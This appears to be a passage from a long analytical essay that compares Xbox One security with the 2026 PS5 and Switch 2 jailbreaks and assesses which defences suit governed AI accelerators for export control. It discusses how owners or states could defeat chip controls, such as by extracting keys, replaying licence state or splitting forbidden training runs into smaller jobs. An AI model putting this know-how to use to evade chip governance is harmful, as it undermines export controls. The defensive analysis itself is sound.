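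On a PC, Pluton is meant to protect the owner. The attacker with physical access is typically a thief who has one laptop and wants the data on it. A thief can restart the laptop as many times as Gaasedelen restarted his consoles, so glitching is still a threat. But Windows can ask for a PIN before it unlocks the disk, and a long enough PIN may protect the data even after a thief has broken the chip, because the chip doesn't contain the PIN. This defence wouldn't work on a console, where the attacker is the owner and would know the PIN.

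PC owners also expect to install whatever software they like, including other operating systems. Pluton therefore protects keys and reports which software has started, whereas the Xbox's security processor also controls which software may run. As a result, PC owners have much less reason to attack Pluton.

Pluton does more than the Xbox's boot ROM, and engineers can't check a large program one instruction at a time. That may be why Chen now promotes CHERIoT, a processor design intended to prevent memory errors. An address is just a number on an ordinary processor, but CHERIoT adds limits on the memory it can reach and a hidden mark that the hardware controls. The processor blocks the use of any address without the mark.

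CHERIoT's main purpose is to contain software bugs, but it might also have made Gaasedelen's attack harder. His last glitch left data from the flash in the place where the processor keeps the address of its next instruction. That data would have had no mark, so the processor should have stopped instead of jumping to it. He would have needed another glitch to defeat that check.

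## Did attackers try less hard? Comparison with the PlayStation 5 and Switch 2

Nobody knows how many people seriously tried to hack the Xbox One, because researchers rarely publish their failures. If very few people tried, the console's long record of resisting attacks is weak evidence of a good design. The evidence on effort is indirect and consists of what attackers stood to gain, the few attempts that became public, and how quickly other consoles were hacked.

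### Why few people may have wanted a break

People who want to pirate Xbox games usually don't need a hacked Xbox. Since 2016 Microsoft has released nearly all of its own new games on Windows, and most big games from other publishers also come out on PC. Pirates still have to get past each PC game's copy protection, but the PC itself doesn't restrict what software they run. In crtasm's Hacker News thread, one commenter assumed there was "a lot less drive" to hack the Xbox because it had never had many big exclusive games.

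This lowers v, which in the earlier inequality is the value of the attack to each owner. Microsoft based its limit on the price of ten games, but an owner who also has a gaming PC gains only the games that the PC can't play. If eight of the ten are on PC, v drops from $600 to $120, and a $150 modchip is no longer worth buying. An owner without a gaming PC still gains the full $600.

### Developer Mode

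Many skilled console hackers care more about running their own programs than about free games, and Microsoft gave them a legal way to run those programs. Microsoft released Developer Mode as a preview in March 2016 and in full that summer. The owner installs a free app from Microsoft's store, then enters the code it shows into an online developer account. The console restarts in Developer Mode, and the owner can send it programs from a PC over the home network. Another restart brings back the normal menus and games. The Series consoles also have Developer Mode.

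An individual developer account required a one-time fee of about $19 until Microsoft dropped it in 2025. Hobbyists have mostly used Developer Mode for emulators. RetroArch, a program that bundles emulators for dozens of older machines, runs on it. The emulators are legal, but the copied games people play on them often aren't.

A console in Developer Mode can't play retail games. The owner's programs run in the System OS, with no access to the Host OS or the hypervisor, so nobody can use the mode to install Linux. On the Xbox One, a program can use at most 1 of the console's 8 gigabytes of memory if it runs as an app, or 5 if it runs as a game. The owner also needs Microsoft's permission, in the form of the account, to switch Developer Mode on.

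Hacking the console also carries a legal risk that Developer Mode avoids. Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony’s Playstation*, explains that US copyright law bans circumventing access controls, with exemptions that the Librarian of Congress renews every three years. These exemptions cover smartphones, smart TVs and routers. For game consoles, they cover only repairs to the optical drive, and the owner must restore the protection afterwards.

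Developer Mode can explain at most part of the Xbox One's resistance to hacking. It came out more than two years after the console, so it can't account for the early years, though Microsoft had said in 2013 that ordinary consoles would eventually double as development machines. It also does nothing for pirates. It probably led some hobbyists not to try hacking the console, and it made the 2024 exploit less exciting, since the exploit gave owners control of much the same environment.

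Letting owners run their own software on a console can satisfy some attackers, but it can also give others a place to start. Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux from 2006 until April 2010, and by the end of 2010 researchers had worked out how to calculate the console's signing key. Console hackers often cite this history as evidence that open machines attract fewer attacks. But George Hotz had announced an attack on the console's hypervisor in January 2010, while Linux was still available, and he had used Linux to carry it out. The Xbox's Developer Mode has the same drawback, since it lets researchers explore the System OS from the inside.

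### Why demand was probably not negligible

Microsoft stopped publishing console sales in 2015, but outside estimates of Xbox One sales range from 50 to 60 million. In the earlier example, a modchip seller who captured all of the gain broke even at 500 consoles, or about one owner in 100,000. A console can have that many willing customers even if very few of its owners want to hack it.

Low sales don't reliably protect a console either. When the commenter in crtasm's thread called the Xbox the least popular major console, another pointed to Nintendo's Wii U, which hackers broke thoroughly even though it sold fewer than 14 million units. The Wii U had games that people couldn't play elsewhere, though, so it is weaker evidence against the explanation that hackers made less effort on the Xbox because its games were also on PC.

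Some people also wanted to hack the Xbox One for the achievement. One commenter in the thread thought hacking any Microsoft product earned a lot of "street-cred", and gave game preservation and cheap computing power as other motives. He also noted that Microsoft never called the console unhackable. Other people began calling it that after it had withstood attacks for years, and the reputation presumably made it a more attractive target.

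Some of the effort that threatened the console was aimed at Windows. The System OS is close to ordinary Windows, which many researchers search for flaws, often for money. Emma Kirkpatrick's flaw came from that search. Low interest in the Xbox doesn't reduce the number of people looking for Windows bugs.

The first publicly documented campaign to glitch the boot ROM, Gaasedelen's, began only in 2024, although hobbyists started copying the console's disks in the month it went on sale and a commenter in the thread wrote of 13 years of dedicated efforts against it. Gaasedelen was new to glitching and took about two years, so an equally determined person who had started in 2014 might have succeeded well before 2026. This is the best evidence that a lack of effort helped the console resist hardware hacking for so long. It isn't conclusive, because other people may have tried and given up quietly,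 and Gaasedelen had advantages that a 2014 attacker lacked, including Tony Chen's public talk and AI tools.

### The PlayStation 5 in September 2026

In the autumn of 2026, hackers released software jailbreaks for the PlayStation 5 and Switch 2. Neither attacked the boot ROM, so they are more comparable to the 2024 Collateral Damage exploit than to Gaasedelen's hardware attack.

Developers published the first exploit for the PlayStation 5's kernel in October 2022, and others followed, but they worked only on old versions of the console's system software (firmware). That made them much less useful to pirates, because new games often won't start on old firmware. Relapse, a jailbreak released on 29 September 2026, works on nearly current firmware. *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked* (Connor, 2026) reports that it covers versions 7.00 to 13.60 on the PS5 and the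 more powerful PS5 Pro, with some warnings about stability.

Sony had released version 13.60 in late July, and the only newer version, 14.00, was 13 days old. Parker (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak May Have Just Opened The Floodgates To Piracy*, pointed out that any PS5 that had been on a shop's shelf for more than a couple of weeks was therefore vulnerable, and that every game from before the September update potentially was too. These included *Marvel's Wolverine*, released two weeks earlier. Users reported that the jailbreak took less than a minute.

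Sony responded by making old firmware less useful. VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026) lists updates on 21 October, 2 November and 18 November, and another in early December, all with the same short note about security fixes. Sony told players they needed the 18 November version to play *Grand Theft Auto 6*, which came out just afterwards. The public jailbreaks reportedly still work only on older versions. But a hacker called Jordy, who had received $50,000 from Sony for reporting a flaw in September, hinted that consoles on the 18 November version might become hackable too.

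Barr reported that Sony's decision to stop making discs for new games "supercharged" efforts to jailbreak the PlayStation in 2026. Sony had announced on 1 July that the change would take effect in January 2028, according to Lilly (2026), in *PlayStation To Go Digital-Only As Sony Confirms No More Game Discs*. Owners who can no longer buy, lend or resell discs have more reason to want control of their consoles. Microsoft had started a scheme that gives Xbox owners digital licences for games they have on disc, and Barr thought this had spared it some of the anger.

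The main evidence that the announcement prompted the burst of activity in September is that the timing fits. Andy Nguyen, a veteran PlayStation hacker known as TheFlow, had already shown a PS5 running Linux in March, four months before the announcement. The approaching release of *Grand Theft Auto 6* gave pirates a separate reason to hack the console, and AI tools were improving over the same months. Any of these could have caused the burst, and nobody has published evidence that would show which did.

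Exploits for the two companies' consoles also differ in what they let owners do. On a PS5, games and menus share one operating system, so someone who takes over its kernel is close to being able to run pirated games. On the Xbox, Collateral Damage reached only the System OS, and the console still couldn't run copied games without a licence. Low demand doesn't explain this difference well, because Microsoft had separated the Game OS from the System OS in 2013, long before anyone publicly tested the separation. However, Microsoft patched the flaw within about a month, so pirates had little time to look for a way round the licences.

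### The Switch 2 in October 2026

Nintendo's Switch 2 had been on sale for 16 months when Sammy Hajhamid released ns2jb, which he believes is the console's first jailbreak. In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) describes it as software-only and effective on version 23.0.1, the latest at the time. It let owners run their own programs, modify games and back up saved games. It was "tethered", meaning owners had to run it again each time the console lost power. It also required a copy of SmileBASIC 4, an app for writing programs on the console.

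Nintendo removed the app from its store within days. *Hackers Begin Dumping Nintendo Switch 2 Games* (Haddick, 2026) reported that by 26 October hackers had extended the jailbreak and could copy whole games and the console's firmware to a PC. On 10 November Nintendo released version 23.5.0, which fixed the vulnerability. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) quotes the developer OatmealDome as saying that individual games still had flaws, but hackers could no longer use them to escape from the game.

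Collateral Damage had followed much the same course. It started with an app in the manufacturer's store and led to copied games, and an update followed within weeks. By this measure, the Switch 2 and the Xbox did about equally well once someone had got in, but the Xbox One lasted several times longer before that happened.

### How much the waiting times can tell

| Console | On sale | First public software exploit of this kind | Wait |
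|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox One | November 2013 | July 2024 | 10.6 years |
| Xbox Series X and Series S | November 2020 | July 2024 | 3.7 years |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 | 1.9 years |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | 1.4 years |

Part of any such gap is luck. Suppose two consoles are equally likely to fall in any given month. The chance that one of them still lasts at least r times as long as the other is

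2 / (1 + r)

The Series consoles lasted about twice as long as the PlayStation 5. If two consoles were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a gap that large about two times in three, so this is hardly evidence of a real difference. The Xbox One lasted 7.6 times as long as the Switch 2. Chance would produce a gap that large about 23% of the time, which is more suggestive but not enough to rule out that the two machines were equally vulnerable.

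The chance of a break in a given month depends on how hard the console is to break and on how many people are trying, so even a gap too large to be luck wouldn't show which console had the better design. If the PS5 attracts twice as many capable attackers as the Series consoles, and each attacker has the same chance of success, they will tend to break the PS5 in half the time. Sony has shipped 100 million PS5s, according to a VGC headline from November, and most estimates for the Series consoles are around a third of that. If effort rises in line with sales, the difference in sales could account for the whole gap between the two.

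Bounties make the comparison even harder. Sony paid $50,000 for one flaw, while the top award Microsoft advertised when it opened its Xbox bounty programme in 2020 was $20,000. A larger bounty attracts more people to look for flaws but also gives them a reason to report what they find privately, so it could raise or lower the number of public jailbreaks.

The PlayStation 4 is a closer match for the Xbox One. It went on sale in the same month, also with an AMD chip, and owners were playing pirated games on it by early 2018. It sold roughly twice as many units as the Xbox One. If a lack of effort alone explains why the Xbox One's software went unbroken until 2024, the console must have had considerably fewer than half as many attackers as the PlayStation 4. That may have been the case, because the Xbox One had fewer exclusive games and gave hobbyists a legal way to run their own software.

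*Grand Theft Auto 6* could eventually provide a better test, because it came out on the PS5 and the Series consoles but not on PC, so pirates can't use a computer instead. But they have little reason to start on a Series X when the PS5's security is already partly broken.

The most useful comparison is how much a break let owners do, because that doesn't depend on the number of attackers. It is much weaker evidence to compare the time before the break, which depends on how many people were trying.

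### What AI assistance changes

For decades, manufacturers have benefited from a shortage of attackers. Hawking said that few people had the skill, the time and the willingness to risk legal trouble that jailbreaking required, and that they often needed months to find each new exploit. He suspected that AI coding tools were behind the faster pace on the PS5, but said it was impossible to know without talking to the hackers.

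Some of them have described how they work. Zwiezen (2026) reports in *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6* that Jordy credited his "trusty AI clanker machine" with finding a flaw in the PS5's hypervisor. TheFlow had found the same flaw and had planned to use it for a Linux release in 2027. Haddick reports that hackers knew how to reach the Switch 2's file system but couldn't do anything useful with it until language models helped them.

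Hajhamid gives the most detailed account. He connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a Switch 2 so that it could press the buttons and see the screen. To restart the console after a crash, he added a gadget designed to flick light switches. He then asked Codex to get its own code running on the console. It failed to do this by itself, but it found the flaw in SmileBASIC that he ended up using. The jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial effort. Once it worked, Codex produced a modified version of *Mario Kart World* in a day.

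So an expert still had to choose the targets and combine the pieces. But this was one attempt with the tools of October 2026, and two weeks is a very short time to produce the first jailbreak of a major console.

In the earlier inequality, AI mainly reduces F, the one-off cost of finding an attack. Consoles that few people attack lose the most years of protection as a result. For example, if a break takes 10,000 hours of skilled work, a console that hobbyists attack for 1,000 hours a year lasts ten years, and a more popular one that gets 5,000 hours a year lasts two. If AI makes each hour ten times as productive, they last one year and about ten weeks, respectively. The less popular console still lasts five times as long, but it has lost nine years of protection, while the other has lost less than two. If the Xbox One's record depended on few people attacking it, a new console with the same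 design is unlikely to match it.

Faster discovery helps manufacturers too. After a third hacker found the PS5 hypervisor flaw, Jordy decided that somebody would eventually claim the bounty, so he reported it to Sony himself. If each person searching has a 5% chance per year of finding a particular flaw, the chance that nobody else finds it within a year is 86% with three other people searching and 8% with fifty. Hackers who save an exploit for the right moment, as TheFlow did, will lose it more often. TheFlow gave up PS5 work after Jordy's report, complaining that the field was now full of "noobs using LLMs", so AI may also drive away some of the experts.

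For software that Microsoft can update, it is therefore unclear which side gains more from AI. No update can fix the boot ROM, so attackers gain more there. AI can help write simulations, as it did for Gaasedelen, and run experiments unattended overnight. Those tasks took up much of his two years, and the next person to attack a boot ROM may need far less time for them. AI can't find a coding mistake in a boot ROM that has none, or reduce the number of restarts a glitch needs once the attacker has the right settings.

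## Which of these defences would work in a governed AI accelerator

The next chip that has to resist attacks by its own buyer may be an AI accelerator, a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) adapted for data centres. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

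A governed accelerator would have controls built into the chip. US lawmakers mainly want them to enforce export rules, but researchers have also proposed using them to check compliance with an international agreement on AI. Two reports from January 2024 set out most of the ideas: *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the think tank Center for a New American Security, and a RAND working paper on hardware-enabled governance.

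### What the controls would do

The simplest control is a location check. As in attestation, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its own key, but here the server also times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

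An owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is enough to tell a chip in Singapore from one in China, but not from one in the Malaysian data centres just across the border in Johor.

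CSET's researchers compared five categories of location check, including video inspections and inventory software. According to Tavenner, only physical inspections and timed pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from another think tank, IAPS, also concluded that manufacturers could add timed checks in software fairly cheaply.

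Timed checks work only if nothing but the chip has its key. Someone who extracted the key could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer on behalf of an accelerator in Shenzhen.

A location check only produces a report that somebody has to act on, whereas a chip with an expiring licence acts by itself. RAND called its version offline licensing, which works like prepaid credit. In a simple design, the chip sends the licence issuer its identity and a fresh random number. The issuer checks its records and returns a signed licence that contains the identity and the number and allows a certain amount of use. When that runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets another licence.

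The random number keeps an owner from using a licence twice, but the chip loses the number when the power goes off. The chip could request a new licence at every start, or it could record each licence in an eFuse. With weekly licences, it would need about 310 eFuses to last six years, which is manageable, but an owner whose power failed on Monday would lose the rest of the week. Hourly licences would limit the loss to less than an hour but require more than 50,000 eFuses.

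Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI accelerators, opposes such controls. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that built-in kill switches would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors. He had a point, because licensing creates a new central target. Whoever steals the issuer's private key can license every chip, much as anyone could sign software for the PlayStation 3 once its key was public. Even without the key, an attacker could stop law-abiding customers' data centres by keeping the issuer offline for long enough.

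RAND's other main proposal was to make each chip accept fast connections only from a fixed set of other chips, whose keys it would check. This is meant to hinder the training of large models, which takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, while still letting small groups of chips do plenty of useful work.

A limit on how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips has to cover every fast route out of it. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs over Nvidia's own links, and 128 over the standard connection to the rest of the server. If the limit covered only Nvidia's links, an owner could still connect chips over the standard connection at about a seventh of the speed. That connection also carries ordinary input and output, so designers can't slow it down much.

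The 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues, propose a more ambitious design. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor how the accelerator is used and check this against rules that can change after the sale. A tamper-resistant enclosure would surround the accelerator and the guarantee processor.

### Law, products and proposals in December 2026

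As of 5 December 2026, no US law requires a control inside an accelerator. The rules in force apply to sales and access. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. This kind of licence applies to the exporter, and the chip does not check for it.

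The Chip Security Act would come closer. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, lists it among three chip bills expected to join the Senate's annual defence bill.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some version of the Chip Security Act could be law within weeks. The final text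 wasn't out when Scott gave his support.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may not change the chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported accelerators. The mechanism can be software, hardware or a programme of site inspections, and any one of these is enough. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed a US company to certify that it still had its chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, makes the good practical objection that an owner who knows when the bill's "periodic" inspections are coming can move the evidence.

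Lawmakers also seem unsure which mechanisms would work. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed a defence-bill amendment that would first have the government identify possible mechanisms. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

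Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of the job by letting customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November the company announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. The software infers location from data that the servers report and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

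Expiring licences and limits on links are still proposals. No manufacturer is publicly known to sell an accelerator that uses either to enforce government rules, though Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

### What accelerators already have

Data-centre GPUs already contain much of the necessary hardware. Nvidia's have secure boot that starts from code in the chip, and each has its own private key for attestation. Since the H100, they have also had a confidential-computing mode, which encrypts data travelling between the GPU and the server's main processor. AMD's accelerators contain a relative of the Xbox One's security processor.

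Nvidia built these features for customers who rent a GPU in somebody else's data centre and don't want the operator to see their data. Those customers will refuse to send data to a chip that fails attestation. A smuggler has no reason to want attestation, and any owner can leave confidential mode off, ignore attestation requests and still train models at full speed.

On the Xbox One, a console that can't prove it is running approved software loses access to Xbox Live. Nothing comparable happens to an accelerator today, although Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a company that won't run its software. That threat may give legitimate businesses a strong incentive to comply. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped customers get approval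 for GPUs. But the threat does nothing to stop a buyer who obtained the chips through a front company and never deals with Nvidia.

### The Xbox choices one by one

The table judges each choice as a defence against an owner who wants to remove the controls.

| Xbox One choice | Does it transfer? | Present on the H100? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security processor on the main die | Fully | Yes | The owner controls everything outside the chip |
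| Separate key for each device | Fully | Yes | Every proposed control has to identify individual chips |
| Staged key derivation | Partly | Unclear | The owner supplies the valuable software |
| Anti-rollback | Fully, if licences expire | Yes | Without them, the owner can refuse updates |
| Small boot ROM | Partly | Yes, but size not public | It protects start-up, while the rules may be in larger firmware |
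| Glitch monitors | Fully | Unclear | Accelerators need power from outside too |
| Memory encryption | Partly | Not for main memory | The memory mostly holds the owner's own data |
| Separate operating systems | Partly | Similar separation | It protects the controls but can't judge the owner's work |

**Security processor.** Harrison and colleagues point out that the features an attacker has to manipulate are a hundred to a million times larger on a circuit board than on a chip. They think designers should treat the chip as the trust boundary even when a state might attack it, because attacking the chip is still harder than attacking the board.

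The security boundary is less clear on a new accelerator than on the Xbox One, because the accelerator may have more than one large die. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, for example, join two in one package. Each die that can do useful work has to depend on the security processor for something it can't run without, such as its clock. Otherwise an owner could try to use the dies without the security processor's control.

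**Separate keys** for each chip matter even more than on a console, because each location check or licence applies to a single chip. Someone who extracts a chip's key can impersonate only that chip.

The chip should also limit how often it signs with its long-lived key, because some side-channel attacks recover a key from recordings of thousands of signatures. If a chip signs any number it receives, its owner can collect those recordings in an afternoon. Harrison and colleagues recommend using long-lived keys only in response to a signed message that nobody can replay. The chip would then answer only genuine location requests, which would total about 8,800 a year at one an hour. That may still be too many, so the chip should use its long-lived key only to approve temporary keys, and sign its answers with those.

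**Staged key derivation.** An Xbox One running altered start-up code can't derive the keys to Microsoft's software. An accelerator's owner, however, supplies the model, the data and most of the programs, and may not need the manufacturer's keys if altered firmware can still multiply matrices. Like the Linux enthusiasts who attacked the original Xbox, and unlike pirates, the owner mainly wants to run their own software.

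Key derivation would still keep the chip's reports reliable. If the attestation key depends on a hash of the firmware, altered firmware can't produce the key it needs to pass as genuine. For altered firmware to also stop the chip from working, the manufacturer would have to encrypt something the hardware needs, such as the low-level code that schedules work on its cores, and make the decryption key depend on the same hash. An owner could respond by writing a replacement for the encrypted part. That would take a lot of work, but other owners could then use the same replacement.

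**Anti-rollback** works the same way on both kinds of chip. Xbox owners install updates because they want to play online, but an accelerator can work for years without contacting its manufacturer. Expiring licences would give operators a reason to update, since the issuer could refuse to renew them for chips with outdated firmware. Data-centre operators will dislike anti-rollback because they often go back to an older version when an update causes problems, and a blown eFuse makes that impossible. The manufacturer could wait a few weeks before requiring the eFuse to be blown, but attackers could still use the old flaw during that time.

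**Small boot ROM.** A GPU designer could write start-up code as short and careful as Microsoft's. If a flaw turns up, a manufacturer that releases a new generation every year or two can fix it in new chips sooner than Microsoft could, though chips already sold will keep it. The difficulty is in the code that runs after the boot ROM.

**Glitch monitors.** In 2021 researchers used voltage glitches to take over the security processor in AMD's server chips, so designers can't assume data-centre hardware resists these attacks. Harrison and colleagues suggest filtering the power and reset signals inside the chip and repeating important checks with random delays between them.

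An accelerator's power draw rises and falls sharply as its workload changes, which could set off false alarms in a sensitive monitor. Giving the security processor its own regulated supply would help. Some false alarms would also be tolerable. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If each chip's monitor raised one false alarm per million hours, a chip somewhere in that cluster would reset about every 61 hours, adding about 5% to the interruptions.

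Microsoft's reasoning about slow attacks doesn't carry over to AI accelerators. A glitch attack that takes 25 hours to succeed is useless to somebody who wants to play a game this evening, but an accelerator may run for three months between restarts, and 25 hours is only about 1% of that time. The chip could have a hardware timer that restarts the security processor every day without disturbing the main cores, so that the owner would need another 25-hour attack for each day of use.

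An accelerator needs a barrier like the Xbox One's hypervisor between the owner's programs and the code that enforces the rules. The barrier may be easier to build in an accelerator, because the owner's programs and the enforcement code can run on different processors. It is enough to enforce a licence or a limit on links, because neither depends on what the owner is computing.

Isolating the owner's software is not enough to enforce a rule about the computation itself, such as a ban on training models above a certain size. An owner could divide a forbidden training run into jobs that each look permitted without escaping that isolation, just as researchers copied Xbox games in 2024 without escaping from the Game OS. The code that enforces the rule would have to recognise that the jobs belong together, possibly across thousands of chips.

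### Memory inside the package

The Xbox One's memory chips are on the circuit board, but an accelerator's main memory consists of stacks of chips sealed in the same package as the processor. In the H100, 5,120 microscopic data wires connect the two inside the package. To record or change that traffic, an attacker would have to open the package without breaking it, and repeat the work for each additional chip. Nvidia considered this protection good enough to leave the H100's main memory unencrypted.

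The usefulness of encrypting memory depends at least as much on what the memory contains as on where it is. Microsoft encrypts the console's memory because it contains games that the owner isn't supposed to copy. An accelerator's memory mostly contains the owner's own model and data, which the owner has no reason to steal, so encrypting it does little to enforce an export rule. Encryption would matter to an AI developer that installs its model on a customer's hardware and wants to keep the model secret, because the developer, like Microsoft, would be protecting its content from the hardware's owner.

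Integrity and freshness are more important than secrecy for governance. Suppose the chip keeps the remaining hours of its licence in main memory. An owner who could restore an old copy of that number would never run out, even if the number were encrypted. If the enforcement code also runs from main memory, an owner who could alter it there could get around the limit too, even if the code were encrypted.

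The most efficient solution is to keep this information on the die, since it takes little space. A list of 1,000 permitted partner chips, at 32 bytes per key, fills 32 kilobytes. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, and protecting all of it against replay would slow down every write just to secure a small amount of data.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated the memory protection that several confidential-computing systems rely on. They attacked memory modules outside the processor, an arrangement that accelerators avoid. But an accelerator in confidential mode works with a server processor whose memory is still outside, so a governance scheme could inherit that weakness if it relied on the server to report what the accelerator is doing. The accelerator should therefore sign its own answers to the location server, check its own licences, and treat the rest of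 the machine as untrusted, as Microsoft treated the Xbox's hard disk.

### Firmware that is too large to check

Microsoft's engineers had only 19 kilobytes of boot code to check, whereas the firmware for the management processor in a recent Nvidia GPU takes up tens of megabytes. The firmware does much of the work that the server's driver used to do, and Nvidia changes it regularly to support new products and fix problems.

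If a careful reviewer checks 100 instructions an hour, the boot ROM's 5,000 to 10,000 instructions would take 50 to 100 hours, so several people could each review all of it. A 40-megabyte file can hold about 10 million instructions, which would take one person 50 years at the same speed. That estimate is too high because part of the file is data, and AI tools can read code much faster than people can. But attackers have the same tools and need only one useful flaw, so reviewers have to find every one and repeat the work for each new version.

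Nvidia has already sold GPUs with a built-in limit on their use, but the limit didn't last. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, a gaming card whose speed it had deliberately cut by about half for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said the driver, chip and firmware checked each other, so nobody could simply remove the limit. Weeks later it accidentally published a test version of the driver that lifted the limit for many users. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that removed the limit from most of the affected cards.

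Nvidia's mining limit had to recognise mining from a program's behaviour, and it relied partly on a large, frequently updated driver. The driver that Nvidia accidentally released removed the need for glitching, and it passed the signature checks because Nvidia had signed it. Every test version made by the manufacturer of a governed accelerator would pose the same danger. The manufacturer could tie each test version to a single chip, as Microsoft does with the Xbox One's development certificates. That defence would transfer fully to an accelerator and costs very little.

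A manufacturer can't shrink all of its firmware to 19 kilobytes, but it can put the enforcement code on a separate small processor with its own memory and let the large firmware run everything else. The small processor would verify licences, check the keys of other chips and control the links. A flaw in the large firmware could then crash the accelerator or expose the owner's data, but it couldn't extend a licence. Petrie and colleagues want their guarantee processor to be auditable for much the same reason.

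This works best for simple rules. Code that verifies a signature and subtracts hours from an allowance can be short and stay the same for years. But code that decides whether a program is training a forbidden model depends on how people write such programs, so it will need updates as their methods change. As a governed accelerator's rules depend on more details of its owner's work, its security will resemble the boot ROM's less and the RTX 3060's more.

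## What changes when the attacker is a state or a data-centre operator

Microsoft could ignore laboratory attacks on the Xbox One because no owner stood to gain more than a few hundred dollars. A company with 10,000 accelerators stands to gain far more, and a government may not need to make a profit.

### How much research an attack would pay for

An attack pays when N(v − c) is greater than F, the one-off cost of finding it. Suppose that removing a restriction is worth v = $20,000 per chip, costs c = $2,000 per chip and works on N = 10,000 chips. With these invented figures, the attack pays as long as the research costs less than

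10,000 × ($20,000 − $2,000) = $180 million

In the earlier console example, $1,000 of laboratory time per device made the attack unprofitable at any scale. Here the same $1,000 would be only 5% of the gain. The company that pays for the research also keeps the whole benefit, whereas a modchip seller has to leave most of it to customers.

Black-market prices in China give a rough idea of the real v. Buyers there pay a premium over the US price to have a chip where export rules forbid it, and a chip that didn't work there would be worth little to them. In mid-2025, according to Tom's Hardware, a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs cost $420,000 to $490,000 in China, about 50% more than in the United States. By April 2026, a server with the newer B300 cost about $1 million, compared with a US list price of around $550,000 (The Next Web, 2026). *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are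 openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price.

With c still at the invented $2,000, those premiums would justify the following spending:

| Server | Premium per chip | Research that 10,000 chips would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| B200, mid-2025 | About $19,000 | $170 million |
| B300, April 2026 | About $56,000 | $540 million |
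| B300, highest asking price, November 2026 | About $340,000 | $3.4 billion |

The premium probably overstates v for a commercial attacker, because part of it pays for smuggling, which somebody would still have to do, and because sellers don't always get their asking price. A government that wants the chips for military work might value them above the market price.

Ten thousand chips is a modest number for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The largest alleged scheme on its list involved about 80,000 chips. With that many chips, an attacker could justify spending $1.44 billion on research under the invented figures.

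### What a richer attacker can do

Microsoft left laboratory attacks on the silicon out of its threat model, but Harrison and colleagues consider them a realistic threat when the attacker is a state. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that even a state couldn't afford to attack thousands of chips this way one by one. That limit doesn't hold if the laboratory finds a flaw or secret that all the chips share, because the expensive work would then be part of the fixed cost, F, instead of the per-chip cost, c.

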